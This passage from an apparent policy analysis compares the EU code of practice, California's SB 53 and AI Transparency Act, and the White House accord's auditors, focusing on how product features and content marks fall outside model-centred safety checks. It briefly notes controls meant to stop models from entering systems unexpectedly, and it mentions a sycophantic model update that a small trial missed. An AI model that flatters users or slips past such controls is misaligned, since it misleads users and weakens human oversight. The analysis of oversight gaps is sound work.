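| California's AI Transparency Act | Since 2 August 2026, with duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027 and for cameras from 2028 | Partly, because platforms must not knowingly strip marks |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, while Meta declined. The code's safety chapter covers severe risks from the most powerful models, such as chemical and biological weapons, major cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation.

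Under the code, a company must update its safety report on a model if it has reason to think its earlier justification no longer holds. The code's examples include giving the model more tools and changing how products integrate it. A new feature can therefore require a new assessment even if the model stays the same. None of the other rules covers feature interactions as clearly. But a company would have no reason to update the report over a missing picture label or a preview that leaks one user's chats, because neither is a risk on that scale.

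SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one.

The law does not require a report just because a developer adds a new feature. A developer could argue, probably successfully, that adding a mailbox connector does not modify the model. A risk also counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the faults in the table above came close to causing that much harm.

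### Laws on marking AI content

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate pictures, sound, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. The marks must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving older systems more time to comply.

A robust mark should survive some editing, so the duty indirectly covers the editing tools that people use afterwards. AI tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the input are exempt. An eraser that removes a small object could be exempt, in which case the law might require the image generator to add a mark without requiring the eraser to keep it. Samsung's visible stamp would not satisfy the duty by itself, because software has to be able to read the mark.

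California's AI Transparency Act covers AI systems with more than a million monthly users that make pictures, video or sound. Providers must add hidden information about the content's origin and, as far as is technically feasible, make it permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. They must also offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible label.

Under this standard, a provider would have difficulty defending an editor that erased the provider's own hidden mark during ordinary use, because a company can test its own editor and, as Wu and colleagues showed, sometimes retrain it. If another company licenses the system, the provider must require that company to keep the system's ability to add marks. But an editing feature added later could destroy the mark in a finished picture without affecting that ability.

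From January 2027, large social networks, file-sharing services and search engines that distribute content in California must not knowingly strip standard origin data, as far as is technically feasible. The rule addresses one of the most common ways this data is lost, which is when a website discards a generator's Content Credentials during upload. The word "knowingly" weakens the rule, because a company that has never tested its upload feature may not know that it removes the data.

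Neither law would clearly have prevented Nikon's failure, in which the camera added a false mark to a picture. For cameras produced from 2028, California requires manufacturers to offer an option to record where a picture came from. More cameras will then be able to sign their pictures, so manufacturers will have more reason to check which shooting modes can make a signature misleading.

### Auditors under the White House accord

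On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on controls for frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, did not sign.

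The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published a set agreed with the companies. By 31 December, the companies are to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and to announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

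According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditors are to "monitor model safety", and the internal controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the published commitments mentions product features.

Some features probably fall within that description. An auditor judging whether a model can reach systems it shouldn't would have to look at its sandbox, connectors and permissions. Monitoring also continues after deployment, when people use the model inside products. But an auditor could follow the same commitments and never examine an image editor, a deleted memory or a shared link.

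Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who may carry out an audit or what makes an auditor independent. If a major risk falls outside a narrow audit, customers may mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so he would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection applies directly to feature interactions, which are easy to leave out when an auditor examines one component.

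Testing on a fixed schedule could help with features added after an audit. Desai describes a new service from two American organisations, AICPA and AIUC, that combines an established audit of company controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These tests take place whether or not anyone decides that a feature is important enough to review. However, a faulty combination of features could still run for almost three months before the next test, which could detect the fault only if the testers included that combination.

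Government testing in the United States also concentrates on models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test powerful models. Newsday reported that an executive order in June created a voluntary process to check the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered.

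### Launching early and repairing later

Companies have good reasons not to test everything before launch. Users combine features in ways testers don't think of, and a company can often repair software on its own servers without asking anyone to install an update. Delay also leaves users less protected when the new feature is itself a safeguard, such as Lockdown Mode. Even a careful audit misses some failures, so a company needs monitoring and a quick way to switch features off.

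Staged release is a compromise in which a small group gets the product first. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers before expanding access for defensive work. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic and Google also reserve their most capable cybersecurity configurations for vetted users. Such restrictions limit who can misuse a dangerous ability, but they protect less against feature interactions, which often involve two ordinary features that the company considers safe for everyone.

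A small first stage also has trouble revealing silent failures. Suppose a new combination exposes the data of one user in 1,000, and one in 100 of those affected notices and reports it. The expected number of reports is:

10,000 users × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.1

10 million users × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 100

The first stage would probably end without a complaint, even though about ten people had lost data. By the time 100 reports arrived from the full release, about 10,000 people would have been affected. A small trial also missed the problem with OpenAI's sycophantic update, because the people who tried it seemed to like it.

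The repair times also show that the argument for fixing problems later is much stronger for some features than for others. OpenAI could restore an earlier model within a day or so of deciding to, and Nikon could suspend a service. Google could not reject every old key without breaking customers' websites and programs that depended on them. Samsung's eraser was on people's phones, and Nikon could not recall the false signatures that cameras had already produced.

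A company can therefore launch sooner if it can quickly withdraw a feature and undo the harm. It can't undo the harm from a leaked email or a false photograph in circulation, even if it can switch the feature off within minutes. For features that risk such harm, the eraser's 2,400 test runs before launch would be a small effort by comparison.

During a staged release, the company can also detect silent failures by planting its own test material, such as labelled emails in each mail folder and marked pictures sent through every editing tool. Automated checks can repeat these tests whenever a feature changes, so the company doesn't have to wait for a customer to notice the fault.
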